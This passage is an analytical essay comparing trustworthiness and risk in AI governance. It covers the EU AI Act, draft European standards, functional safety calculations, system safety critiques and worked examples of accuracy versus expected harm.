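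A provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market) can keep a system out of the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. A tool that profiles people, such as one that scores applicants by their personal traits, is always high-risk.

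The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and mostly reinforced this emphasis on purpose. AI inside a product does not count as a safety component if it serves only a purpose such as convenience or non-safety quality control. But if its failure would endanger health and safety, it counts regardless of its purpose and however rarely it fails.

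One new rule is an exception because it makes a system's legal category depend partly on the system's quality. The amendment bans certain AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. When a system is not intended to produce this material but such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, the ban on selling it applies only if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

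### A hiring tool under the Act

The vendor first has to check that its tool isn't banned. Suppose it wants to add a feature that infers applicants' emotions from video interviews. Article 5 bans emotion inference in the workplace, however accurate it is, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices extend the ban to recruitment.

Without that feature, the tool is legal but high-risk, so Article 9 requires the vendor to have a risk management system. The vendor must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Suppose it finds that the tool gives lower scores to people with employment gaps, which disadvantages many mothers. It should first try to fix this in the design, for instance by removing employment gaps from the score.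 If some of the problem remains, it can add a control, such as having a recruiter review low scores. It must also give employers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be acceptable.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, if most employers in a city buy the same hiring tool, an applicant whom it underrates may be unable to find work. The provider can make the tool more accurate but has little control over how many employers use it, so some of this harm probably falls outside the provider's risk assessment.

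The properties come next, in Articles 10 to 15.

| Article | Requirement | What the vendor might do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Data governance | Check whether the training data represent the applicants and contain harmful biases |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Write a file from which authorities can judge compliance |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Build the tool to log its operation automatically |
| 13 | Transparency to the user organisation | Tell employers how accurate the tool is and where it fails |
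| 14 | Human oversight | Let a recruiter understand, question and override a score |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test the tool's errors and protect it against manipulation |

Most of NIST's trustworthiness properties have a counterpart in the EU AI Act, although fairness enters mainly through the rules on data. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number, so the vendor has to determine the level from the tool's purpose and risks. But the Act requires these properties whether or not the vendor can show that they reduce risk. The vendor would still have to provide logging, for example, even if it proved that logs had never prevented an unfair rejection.

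Turning such duties into software is difficult. Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025), in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, argue that existing risk-based approaches focus on categories of application and are largely disconnected from design choices. They propose a common vocabulary linking each component of a system to the properties it helps or harms. In their example, a recommender that behaves consistently may support robustness but worsen bias by relying too much on popular items. A hiring tool that favours the most common career paths could have the same problem.

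For most employment systems, the vendor checks its own compliance, with no outside assessor. The employer also has duties, including assigning competent people to oversee the tool and telling applicants that it is in use. But the Act requires a separate assessment of the impact on fundamental rights only from public bodies, private organisations providing public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. An ordinary private employer is exempt, although it knows much better than the vendor what happens to people with low scores.

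### Dates and missing standards

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the 2027 date covers employment systems.

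The standards matter because the AI Act sets few numerical thresholds. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write "harmonised" standards. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

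CEN-CENELEC has so far finished one of the standards for the AI Act. Its *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication in July of a standard on quality management systems for AI providers, which covers how a provider organises its work. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The vendor of the hiring tool still has no cited standard to follow for the risk management in Article 9 or the properties in Articles 10 to 15.

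Risk management and trustworthiness have separate draft standards. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", which is a clear break with ISO 31000. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, had treated ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 as strong candidates for harmonisation, but the European committee wrote its own risk standard, modelled on product safety. Under prEN 18228, the vendor would have to record harm to applicants whether or not their welfare was one of its objectives.

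The trustworthiness draft, prEN 18229, has become narrower. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, still has an abstract about the "characteristics of trustworthiness" in general, but Part 1 is now titled "Logging". Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists Part 2 on transparency and Part 3 on human oversight, with separate drafts for bias, cybersecurity and datasets. The committee therefore has no single standard for trustworthiness, and vendors will have to use several documents to cover all its properties.

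The separate drafts depend on each other. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the logging draft, takes its definitions of harm and hazard from the risk draft. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights even if the person is unaware of it, which suits hiring, since rejected applicants seldom learn why. The provider also chooses its level of logging based on the possible harm. If the harm would be irreversible, for example, the provider has to keep logs long enough to identify the harm and trace its cause. Here, as in McClean's argument about driverless vehicles, a riskier system needs more of a trustworthiness property.

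Both drafts could still change. The German public consultation on the risk draft closed on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and CEN gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard. To save time, the standards bodies decided that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the result of this consultation stage is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee would then address comments in the next version. A well-founded objection to the risk draft might therefore not affect the first version companies use.

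### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the EU conflated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal, which they studied, aimed to promote trustworthy AI by reducing its risks to an acceptable level. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, they concluded that the EU's conception of trust was too simple. They consider it uncertain whether the law can produce trust among citizens, and they argue that people's trust may not match how trustworthy the systems are.

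Accepting a system's risk is different from trusting it. A regulator could reasonably accept a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants if human recruiters wrongly reject more. An applicant might still have good reason not to trust it, because she can't check how it scored her or has had bad experiences with the employer. The regulator weighs the harm against an alternative, in this case human recruiters. Whether the applicant should rely on the tool also depends on her evidence and on who operates it.

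The final text provides some support for their criticism. The Act uses "trustworthy" in its statement of purpose but doesn't define it, although it does define "risk". Recital 64 also gives the same requirements two purposes, to mitigate risks and "to ensure a high level of trustworthiness". The drafters apparently expected the two to go together.

The Act's operative articles separate trustworthiness and risk more clearly. Legislators class a use as high-risk before anyone examines the system, and meeting every requirement doesn't remove the system from that class. The best evidence for the separation is Article 82, which covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. It requires national authorities to make the company deal with that risk, which would be unnecessary if compliance meant that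 the risk was acceptable. An authority could therefore act against the hiring tool even if its data, logs and accuracy all met the Act's requirements.

So the conflation that Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt identified remains mainly in the Act's language and aims. It could still matter in practice, because an employer may check a compliant tool's scores less carefully if the vendor advertises it as "trustworthy". Authorities can use Article 82 only once they know about a problem.

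### How much residual risk is acceptable

The Act requires that residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". That phrase doesn't specify who judges, but in practice the provider will usually make the first judgment.

In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) examined this problem in the Commission's proposal that providers reduce risks "as far as possible". They called this criterion unworkable, especially on a narrow reading, because it promotes neither a proportionate burden nor trustworthiness. For example, the vendor of the hiring tool could eliminate wrongful rejections by passing every application to a recruiter, but this would make the tool unnecessary.

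They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and a weighing of costs and benefits. They drew on negligence law, where courts ask whether somebody took reasonable precautions, and on EU rules for medical devices. A rough version of the idea is that a precaution is worthwhile if its cost C is less than the harm it prevents:

C < Δp × s

Here Δp is the reduction in the expected number of harmful events, and s is the severity of each event in money. Suppose an annual audit costs €60,000 and prevents 30 wrongful rejections, each valued at €3,000. It prevents €90,000 of harm, so the vendor should pay for it. A second audit at the same price would prevent only five more rejections, or €15,000 of harm. A strict rule of "as far as possible" would require both audits, while a reasonableness test would probably require only the first.

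This calculation is weak because the vendor pays for the audits but other people suffer the rejections, so the vendor has an incentive to value a rejection at as little as €1,000. Many people would also refuse to put a price on discrimination. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recognised that these are value judgements and argued that they need public legitimacy, through detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and meaningful input from the people affected.

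The final Act is a compromise. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", which taken literally would still require the second audit. But Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce, and it calls for an appropriate balance between measures, so providers have some room to consider cost.

CEN-CENELEC's draft risk standard would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It does include an annex on setting those criteria for interferences with fundamental rights. One vendor might accept 2% wrongful rejections and another 10%, and both might be able to follow the standard, although an authority could later disagree with either. This is better than having no criteria, because each vendor has to commit to something that others can challenge, but it is still far from the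 public legitimacy that Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted.

Public involvement in the standards is also in dispute. In January 2025, a complainant to the European Ombudsman questioned the Commission about transparency rules at the standards bodies and the diversity of experts on the AI committee. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. If private committees let companies decide how much risk is acceptable, and few outsiders can follow the committees' work, applicants have little say in either the standards or the companies' decisions.

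### The case for the European approach

Defenders of the standards have a good argument for leaving out numerical thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that AI is usually one component of a larger system of software, people and procedures. For example, a program that predicts equipment failure has little direct effect. The risk depends on how operators interpret its warnings and whether false alarms lead them to ignore it. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so no general standard could set one threshold for both.

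The proposed solution has two layers. General standards would set out common methods for managing risk, testing and keeping records, and sector standards would add thresholds. The same robustness test could then be used for a hospital and a railway, with a different threshold for each. This fits the Act's structure well because it measures the properties in a common way while letting the required level depend on the use.

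They also argue that legal duties remain general principles until someone breaks them down into auditable tasks. Without standards, every provider would have to invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors could hardly compare them. They claim that standards make it possible to compare systems, notice when one gets worse, and hold providers to what they said, but not that standards solve AI safety.

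This is a convincing defence of separating methods from thresholds, but it depends on the second layer existing. Portail Qualité lists no recruitment standard among the major European drafts. Medicine already has device rules and specialist regulators, whereas a hiring vendor may have to choose its own thresholds for some time. The European approach is therefore likely to work best in sectors that already had a tradition of safety assessment, and less well in some Annex III uses that AI made newly important.

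### What each text assesses

| Text | Object of assessment | Where the properties enter |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | The organisation's AI activities | As possible objectives, with some missing properties as sources of risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management system | As possible objectives, supported by controls |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | A system and its foreseeable uses | As considerations when identifying benefits and harms to people |
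| AI Act, Article 6 and Annex III | The use | They generally don't affect the classification |
| AI Act, Article 9 | A system in its intended use and foreseeable misuse | As ways to reduce risk |
| AI Act, Articles 10 to 15 | The system | As legal requirements in their own right |
| EN 18286 | The provider's quality management system | Indirectly, through the processes meant to produce them |
| prEN 18228 (draft) | A system in its intended use and foreseeable misuse | As characteristics to examine when identifying hazards |
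| prEN 18229 (draft, three parts) | The system | As requirements for logging, transparency and human oversight, with the level of logging depending on possible harm |

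## Conceptual arguments for one dimension or two

NIST's initial draft, the ISO/IEC standards and the EU AI Act all connect trustworthiness with risk, but they make different claims about the connection. It can be read in at least four ways, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes just reading it differently.

| Reading | Claim | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | A more trustworthy system always carries less risk | NIST's draft of March 2022 |
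| Objective | Properties such as fairness are goals, and risk is uncertainty about reaching them | ISO/IEC 23894 |
| Control | Properties work as safeguards that turn the inherent risk of a use into a lower residual risk | Article 9 of the AI Act |
| Requirement | The greater the inherent risk of a use, the more trustworthy the system has to be | The draft European standard on logging |

A single counterexample refutes the inverse reading, and the objective reading concerns an organisation's own targets, not harm in general. The two remaining readings, control and requirement, follow from the same equation, although they appear to contradict each other because trustworthiness goes with low risk on the first and high risk on the second.

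### A worked example from functional safety

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with automatic safeguards, such as a device that shuts off the flow into a tank when the pressure gets too high. Its general standard is IEC 61508, and Part 5 (IEC, 2010) covers the relationship between risk and "safety integrity", which roughly means a safeguard's ability to work when something goes wrong.

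Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a chapter for engineering students in Norway, uses the example of a pressurised tank. If an outlet valve closes unexpectedly, the pressure builds up and the safeguard has to act before the tank bursts. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a help page that reproduces IEC's own explanation, gives the formula for a safeguard that rarely has to act:

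h = d × p

Here d is the number of demands per year, p is the probability that the safeguard fails on a demand, and h is the resulting number of hazardous events per year, in this case burst tanks. To find out how reliable the safeguard must be, an engineer chooses a tolerable value of h and divides it by d.

Suppose that dangerous pressure builds up in Tank A once a decade on average, and that the owner will tolerate one burst every 5,000 years. Pressure will build up about 500 times in that period, so the safeguard may fail only one time in 500. In Tank B, pressure builds up once a year, so with the same tolerance its safeguard may fail only one time in 5,000.

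IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. SIL 2 covers probabilities from 0.001 up to 0.01, and SIL 3 covers those from 0.0001 up to 0.001. Tank A therefore needs a SIL 2 safeguard, and Tank B needs SIL 3. Tank B is a borderline case, because Lundteigen rates a safeguard that faces one or more demands a year by its dangerous failures per hour instead. Tank B still needs SIL 3 on that measure, because 0.0002 failures a year is about 0.000000023 an hour.

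| Tank and safeguard | Demands per year (d) | Chance of failure on demand (p) | Bursts per year (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank A with a weak safeguard | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Tank A with the safeguard it needs | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Tank B with Tank A's safeguard | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Tank B with a slightly inadequate safeguard | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Tank B with the safeguard it needs | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

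When an engineer upgrades Tank A's safeguard, trustworthiness goes up and risk goes down, as on the control reading. An inspector touring a well-run plant finds the most reliable safeguards on the most dangerous tanks, as on the requirement reading. Both observations are correct because the engineer keeps d fixed, so h falls with p, while the inspector compares tanks with the same h, where p is lower because d is higher.

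Suppose Tank B's owner saves money by buying the slightly inadequate safeguard. It is four times as reliable as the one Tank A needs, yet Tank B bursts two and a half times as often as Tank A. If the inspector compared only these two tanks, he or she might wrongly conclude that reliable safeguards cause explosions. Similarly, hospital patients in intensive care get the closest monitoring and are among the most likely to die.

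This probably explains how NIST could call trustworthiness and risk inversely related while Chris McClean called trust and risk directly proportional. It also means a survey of many AI systems can't easily establish whether trustworthiness properties reduce harm. A researcher has to compare systems with and without a given property in the same use.

Some definitions of trustworthiness adopt the requirement reading. *Assurance and trustworthiness*, part of NIST's guidance on security controls, defines trustworthy systems as those "believed to be capable of operating within a defined risk tolerance". By that definition, the safeguards that the two tanks need are equally trustworthy, although one is ten times as reliable as the other. Tank A's safeguard would become untrustworthy if it were moved to Tank B, even though the safeguard itself would be the same.

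How reliable a safeguard has to be also depends on the other safeguards. If Tank A has a mechanical relief valve that fails one time in ten, its electronic safeguard can be allowed to fail on 2% of demands, which is only SIL 1. But multiplying the two failure rates works only if the safeguards are independent, so that whatever disables one leaves the other working. Omron's page gives the same condition for a safeguard and the equipment it protects. When an employer uses a recruiter as a second safeguard behind a hiring tool, the same error could get past both if the recruiter sees the tool's score before reading the application.

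### Applying the arithmetic to AI

Nobody can do this calculation properly for most AI systems. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives two main reasons. It is hard to set a tolerable level of risk for failures that are new and unpredictable, including ethical ones. Also, many techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification, don't transfer to machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

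Lundteigen writes that the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI. One reason is that the specification of a trained system is implicit in its data, so engineers have no explicit document to check the system against. ISO and IEC published a technical report in 2024 on possible ways to use AI in safety functions, and they are developing it into a formal standard.

Whatever the exact numbers, if one use of a system creates more danger than another, the system must be better or have better safeguards in that use to leave people with the same residual risk. The AI Act already works roughly like this, but it provides no way to calculate how much better a high-risk system has to be.

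### Reliability without safety, and safety without reliability

The engineering case for keeping two records comes mainly from Nancy Leveson, who studies software in dangerous systems. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that reliability and safety are different properties and that neither implies the other. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses.

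Her main example of reliability without safety is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, as expected. The engineers who wrote the onboard software had been told that such signals would indicate a landing, so the software shut down the engines too early and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their specifications, so making either more reliable would not have helped.

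Leveson cites fail-safe designs as examples of safety without reliability. A train that stops whenever it loses its signal may be late every day without hurting anybody. Human operators can also be unreliable but safe if they prevent an accident by ignoring a prescribed procedure that would be dangerous in the circumstances. By contrast, the operators at Three Mile Island, the US nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, contributed to the accident by following their training.

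The two properties can even conflict. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it may do more damage when it bursts, because the pressure inside is higher. Similarly, the best protections against a nuclear bomb detonating by accident also make it less likely to detonate when somebody wants it to.

In a column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is safe only in the desert. This example bears most directly on AI frameworks because the only difference is who is exposed, as when the same face recognition model is used to unlock a phone and to identify people along a protest route.

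Leveson's examples prove that reliability and safety don't always occur together, but they don't establish how often one occurs without the other. In most cars, more reliable brakes presumably prevent accidents. Reliability and safety are also both on NIST's list, so Leveson has only distinguished one trustworthiness property from another, as a defender of the AI RMF could point out. But the definitions of accuracy, transparency and explainability, like that of reliability, don't mention harm, so these properties could also occur without safety, or safety without them.

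She also rejects the kind of probability estimate that the tank example relies on. She has examined hundreds of accident reports and writes that in virtually every case, a risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. But accident reports are a biased sample, because nobody writes one when an assessment is right and nothing goes wrong. She argues more convincingly that these assessments usually cover random hardware failures and leave out accidents like the Mars lander's, in which no part fails.

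### System safety applied to AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's work to AI, using predictive policing as one example. Developers may adjust a crime prediction model until it passes a test for bias. But if officers already use their discretion to make more arrests in certain neighbourhoods, they can continue to do so with the model's help, and the data from those arrests may train the next version. Adjusting the model alone therefore cannot keep out bias that comes from police decisions.

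Dobbe recommends drawing the boundary of the analysis around the police as well as the model. Under this approach, whoever or whatever controls a process needs four things:

- a goal that includes safety constraints
- the power to affect the situation
- feedback about what is happening
- an adequate model of the process

Predictive policing software arguably gets poor feedback, because police can count arrests much more easily than crimes. An assessor who scored the software only for accuracy and fairness would have no reason to check for this problem. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the risks of advanced AI, although it welcomes that report's mention of system safety.

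Khlaaf makes a different distinction, between safety and alignment. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems follow human goals and values. Khlaaf regards this as a kind of system requirement, because it concerns whether a system does what somebody wants. Safety concerns harm to others, including harm caused by a system doing what was intended. In these terms, the Moscow cameras met their requirement when they found Nikolay Glukhin, and that was how they harmed him. An alignment researcher could reply that Glukhin's values should count alongside those of the police, but taking them into account requires working out how the system affects him, which is part of a risk assessment.

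Khlaaf also criticises audits that test a system's general properties without specifying where it will operate. Khlaaf proposes borrowing a concept from automated driving, the "operational design domain", which describes the conditions in which a vehicle should work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather isn't necessarily safe on city streets or in a storm. For general-purpose models, Khlaaf recommends a separate risk assessment for every intended use.

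This suggests that a developer could test a model's properties once, and each organisation that uses the model could assess its own risk. That division would not work perfectly, because the properties also vary with the conditions. The car's cameras probably work less well in a storm, so an accuracy figure from a sunny highway would be misleading about the car's accuracy there, as well as its risk. Some tests would have to be repeated for each use, whether the framework had one record or two.

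### "A Mulching Proposal"

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) presents an extreme version of the case for treating trustworthiness and risk as separate dimensions. It is a satire written as a sincere case study of Logan-Nolan Industries, an invented company that turns elderly people into food. An algorithm looks for people over 60 with few social connections, and drones collect them. The paper "audits" the algorithm for fairness, accountability and transparency, a common summary of what made an algorithm ethical.

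In the fairness audit, the algorithm at first selects 44.6% of white cisgender men but only 1.1% of white non-binary people. After the company adds data on 3,000 more people, the rates for all thirty demographic groups lie between 41.2% and 56.9%, with the rate for white cisgender men unchanged. The system is now far fairer but also far more dangerous to nearly everyone. If each group counts equally, the average selection rate has risen from about 9% to about 50%.

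For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object. The family can appeal within 30 days of the killing, and if it wins, the company provides a replacement elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists every variable the algorithm considered and the person's scores, and a public website lets people test the model on themselves. The paper concedes that some readers might object to the premise, since the problem may be that "they're making people into sausage".

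This system would fail NIST's safety criterion because a machine that kills people isn't safe. The satire therefore refutes a list of three properties, not the AI RMF. But the machine could score well on the rest of NIST's list, except perhaps on privacy.

Another possible reply is that ten seconds to object isn't real accountability. This is surely right when the person is about to die, but ten seconds would be plenty for objecting to a song recommendation. An assessor has to know what is at stake before judging how much accountability is enough, so this reply leads back to the requirement reading.

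A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), applies the satire to "pluralistic" alignment, which aims to make language models serve people with different values. The new model can accommodate whichever group a society might prefer to mulch, such as the elderly, women or immigrants. It could fit the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations, even though it selects people to be mulched, if those people don't count as stakeholders.

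### Overlapping definitions

The simplest argument against treating trustworthiness and risk as separate dimensions is that they overlap. On its computer security website, NIST describes trustworthiness as including safety, along with privacy, reliability, resilience and security. If safety is part of trustworthiness, and a safe system is one with little risk of harm, then trustworthiness and risk can't be independent.

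This is correct, but two records can be useful even if they are correlated, as with height and weight. The main danger is that a company could count the same hazard twice, once as a lack of safety and once as a risk. It could avoid this by moving safety into the risk record and keeping properties such as accuracy and explainability in the trustworthiness record.

### Systems that do not work

A more substantial objection is that AI systems that don't work cause a great deal of harm. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that AI's critics, like its promoters, tend to assume that it works. For example, some disinformation researchers accepted companies' claims that recommendation algorithms could control how people vote. If failure is the main problem, making systems work is the main remedy, and trustworthiness might be a good guide to risk after all.

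The researchers started with a database of over 800 incidents and controversies compiled by journalists. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a supposedly AI or data-driven system had failed and harmed somebody, and used them to develop a classification of failures.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Software that claims to infer "criminality" from a person's appearance |
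| Engineering failures | A smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that people could switch off by accident, because it responded to a wave of the hand |
| Failures after deployment | A search engine that answered a question about seizures with a list of things not to do |
| Communication failures | A company that advertised AI accounting but had human accountants do most of the work |

In one case, the government suspected foreign students in the UK of having someone else take their English test. The testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating and classified about 34,000 of 58,459 tests (58%) as invalid. The Home Office began cancelling visas without getting an expert opinion on the quality of the evidence. Experts later gave estimates of the error rate ranging from 1% to 30%. If those rates applied to the invalid results, roughly 340 to 10,000 of them were wrong. A more accurate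 system would have done less harm to honest students.

The 283 cases can't establish what share of AI harm comes from failure, because the researchers selected them for involving failure. They left out cases like Glukhin's, in which the technology did what its operator wanted. The cases also end in 2021, and AI systems have become much more capable since then, so systems that work may account for a larger share of the harm today.

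The disagreement with Leveson is also partly about terminology. Raji and colleagues count missing safety features, such as a working appeals process, as engineering failures, whereas Leveson would probably say that many of the systems involved met their specifications but were unsafe. But to keep out wider ethical concerns, Raji and colleagues refuse to define functionality as meeting stakeholders' expectations. ISO/IEC define trustworthiness in almost exactly that way, so a claim about functionality doesn't automatically extend to trustworthiness as a whole.

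Their argument may even support keeping two records. They call functionality "a necessary first step" towards protecting people, and write that "if a product works, we can weigh its costs and benefits". A product that doesn't work should not be on the market, so a regulator can reject it without this weighing. If a product does work, the regulator still has to weigh it, and needs to know about its harms as well as its function. A regulator could therefore test whether products work first, then assess the risk of those that do.

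### Testing before release

Trustworthiness properties have a practical advantage because a developer can test many of them before releasing a system. The vendor of a hiring tool can measure its error rate on old applications, but it can't count the people who lose jobs because of the tool until employers start using it. Raji and colleagues similarly argue that claims about whether a product works are often easier to measure and harder to dispute than claims about other harms. This may be a reason for a framework to rely on properties that people can measure.

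But tests before release are less conclusive than they look. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reproduces the classification by Raji and colleagues, warns that some functionality problems may appear only in real use. Exhaustive testing is also impossible. Leveson cites an estimate that the software in one aircraft collision avoidance system had 10⁴⁰ possible states. More importantly, she argues that testing can only establish whether software meets its requirements, while nearly all software accidents come from unsafe requirements. For example, the Mars lander's software could have passed a complete test against its specification.

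Developers can also estimate risk, at least partly, before release. In a hazard and operability study of a chemical plant, a group of experts goes through the design section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, pressure rose or flow fell. They rate how often each problem might occur and how bad it would be. The vendor of a hiring tool could likewise ask what would happen if recruiters stopped reading applications with low scores, or if most employers in a city bought the tool. The answers would be rough, and another group might give different ones, but the vendor would learn more from them about the danger to applicants than from a precise error rate.

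### Reporting the flattering score

Two records could also make it easier to mislead people. A vendor whose tool is accurate but risky might advertise its accuracy and leave out the risk assessment. The vendor couldn't do this if the framework produced only a single rating that took both into account.

Whoever designs a single rating has to decide how much accuracy makes up for how much danger. A vendor might then raise its rating by improving its documentation while its system stayed just as dangerous, and buyers couldn't tell because they would see only the final number.

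Functional safety has a better solution, which is to report what a system achieves next to what the use requires. A buyer who knows that Tank B needs a safeguard that works on 99.98% of demands can see that one that works on 99.8% would fail ten times too often, although that figure sounds excellent. Lundteigen notes that engineers always assign a SIL to a specific safety function, not to the safety system itself, which makes it harder to carry a good rating from one use to another. For AI, someone other than the vendor would have to set the required level, because a vendor that sets its own can choose one that its product already meets.

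## Mathematical results on accuracy, fairness and expected harm

Accuracy is the share of cases that a system gets right. It counts every error equally, but risk depends on how much harm each error does, so a more accurate system can be riskier than a less accurate one.

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have, and can choose between two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
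|---|---|---|
| Ill people missed | 10 | 80 |
| False alarms | 290 | 20 |
| Total errors | 300 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 99% |
| Harm, if a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1 | 1,290 | 8,020 |

Model B makes a third as many errors but causes over six times as much harm. It would be the better choice only if a miss were less than about 3.9 times as bad as a false alarm, which is implausible for a serious disease. A program that declared everybody healthy would also be 99% accurate, and would cause 10,000 units of harm. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) give the same warning about rare cancers in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*.

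*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) argues more generally that a developer who trains a model to be as accurate as possible has implicitly decided that a correct prediction is worth the same for everyone. The developer could instead give more weight to the people who gain most from a correct prediction. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) tests this idea on public data about people's incomes and finds that welfare can rise significantly with relatively little loss of accuracy. A developer has to measure both to know whether this is true of a particular model.

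### Weighing misses against false alarms

Medical statisticians often use a measure called net benefit, which takes the costs of errors into account. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, explains it for clinicians. A doctor first chooses a threshold t, the lowest chance of illness at which treatment is worthwhile. The net benefit is then:

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

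Here TP is the number of ill people the model flags, FP is the number of false alarms, and n is the number of people screened. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, t is 1/101, or about 1%, and each false alarm counts a hundredth as much as a correctly flagged patient. Model A's net benefit is 0.0087 and model B's is 0.0020, so net benefit reverses the ranking by accuracy.

Hoessly also gives two checks. A model is better than treating nobody if the rate of illness among the people it flags is above the threshold. It is better than treating everybody if the rate among the people it doesn't flag is below the threshold. Model B passes the second check only narrowly, because 80 (0.8%) of the 9,960 people it doesn't flag are ill. The hospital could do nearly as well by following up with all 10,000 people, for a total harm of 9,900.

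A related property is calibration, which means that predicted risks match what happens. For example, of the patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about 10% fall ill. Hoessly cites a proof that decisions based on a calibrated model are, on average, no worse than treating everybody or treating nobody. This is one of the few results that connect a trustworthiness property to less harm with few other assumptions, but it compares the model only with two crude alternatives and holds only on average. If a model gives everyone a 10% risk when the true figures are 15% for men and 5% for women, it is calibrated for the population as a whole. A doctor who follows the model and treats anyone whose predicted risk is above 8% will treat every woman, although women would be better off untreated.

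### Growth in use

A system that makes errors in 4% of 10,000 decisions makes 400 errors. If its developer halves the error rate to 2%, and people then use the system for 30,000 decisions, it makes 600 errors. Each decision is safer, but the system harms more people in total. Halving an error rate lowers the number of errors only if use less than doubles.

Whether this matters depends on what happened to the other 20,000 people before the system expanded. If officials had been deciding those cases by hand with a 5% error rate, they would have made 1,000 errors, and expanding the system would cut the total from 1,400 to 600. But if nobody had been making such decisions, as when a shop starts scanning every customer's face, the 200 additional errors are new harm.

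An agency can also do more good by screening more people than by predicting more accurately. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares these two ways of finding the people who most need help. In a simple statistical model, a small increase in screening capacity often helps at least as much as a small improvement in prediction, and the advantage of screening more people is even greater for larger improvements. An agency that spends its whole budget on a better algorithm may therefore help fewer people than one that hires more caseworkers.

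### When greater accuracy lowers harm

For a system that makes yes-or-no predictions, the earlier sum of probability times severity becomes:

H = N × [p × m × c₁ + (1 − p) × f × c₂]

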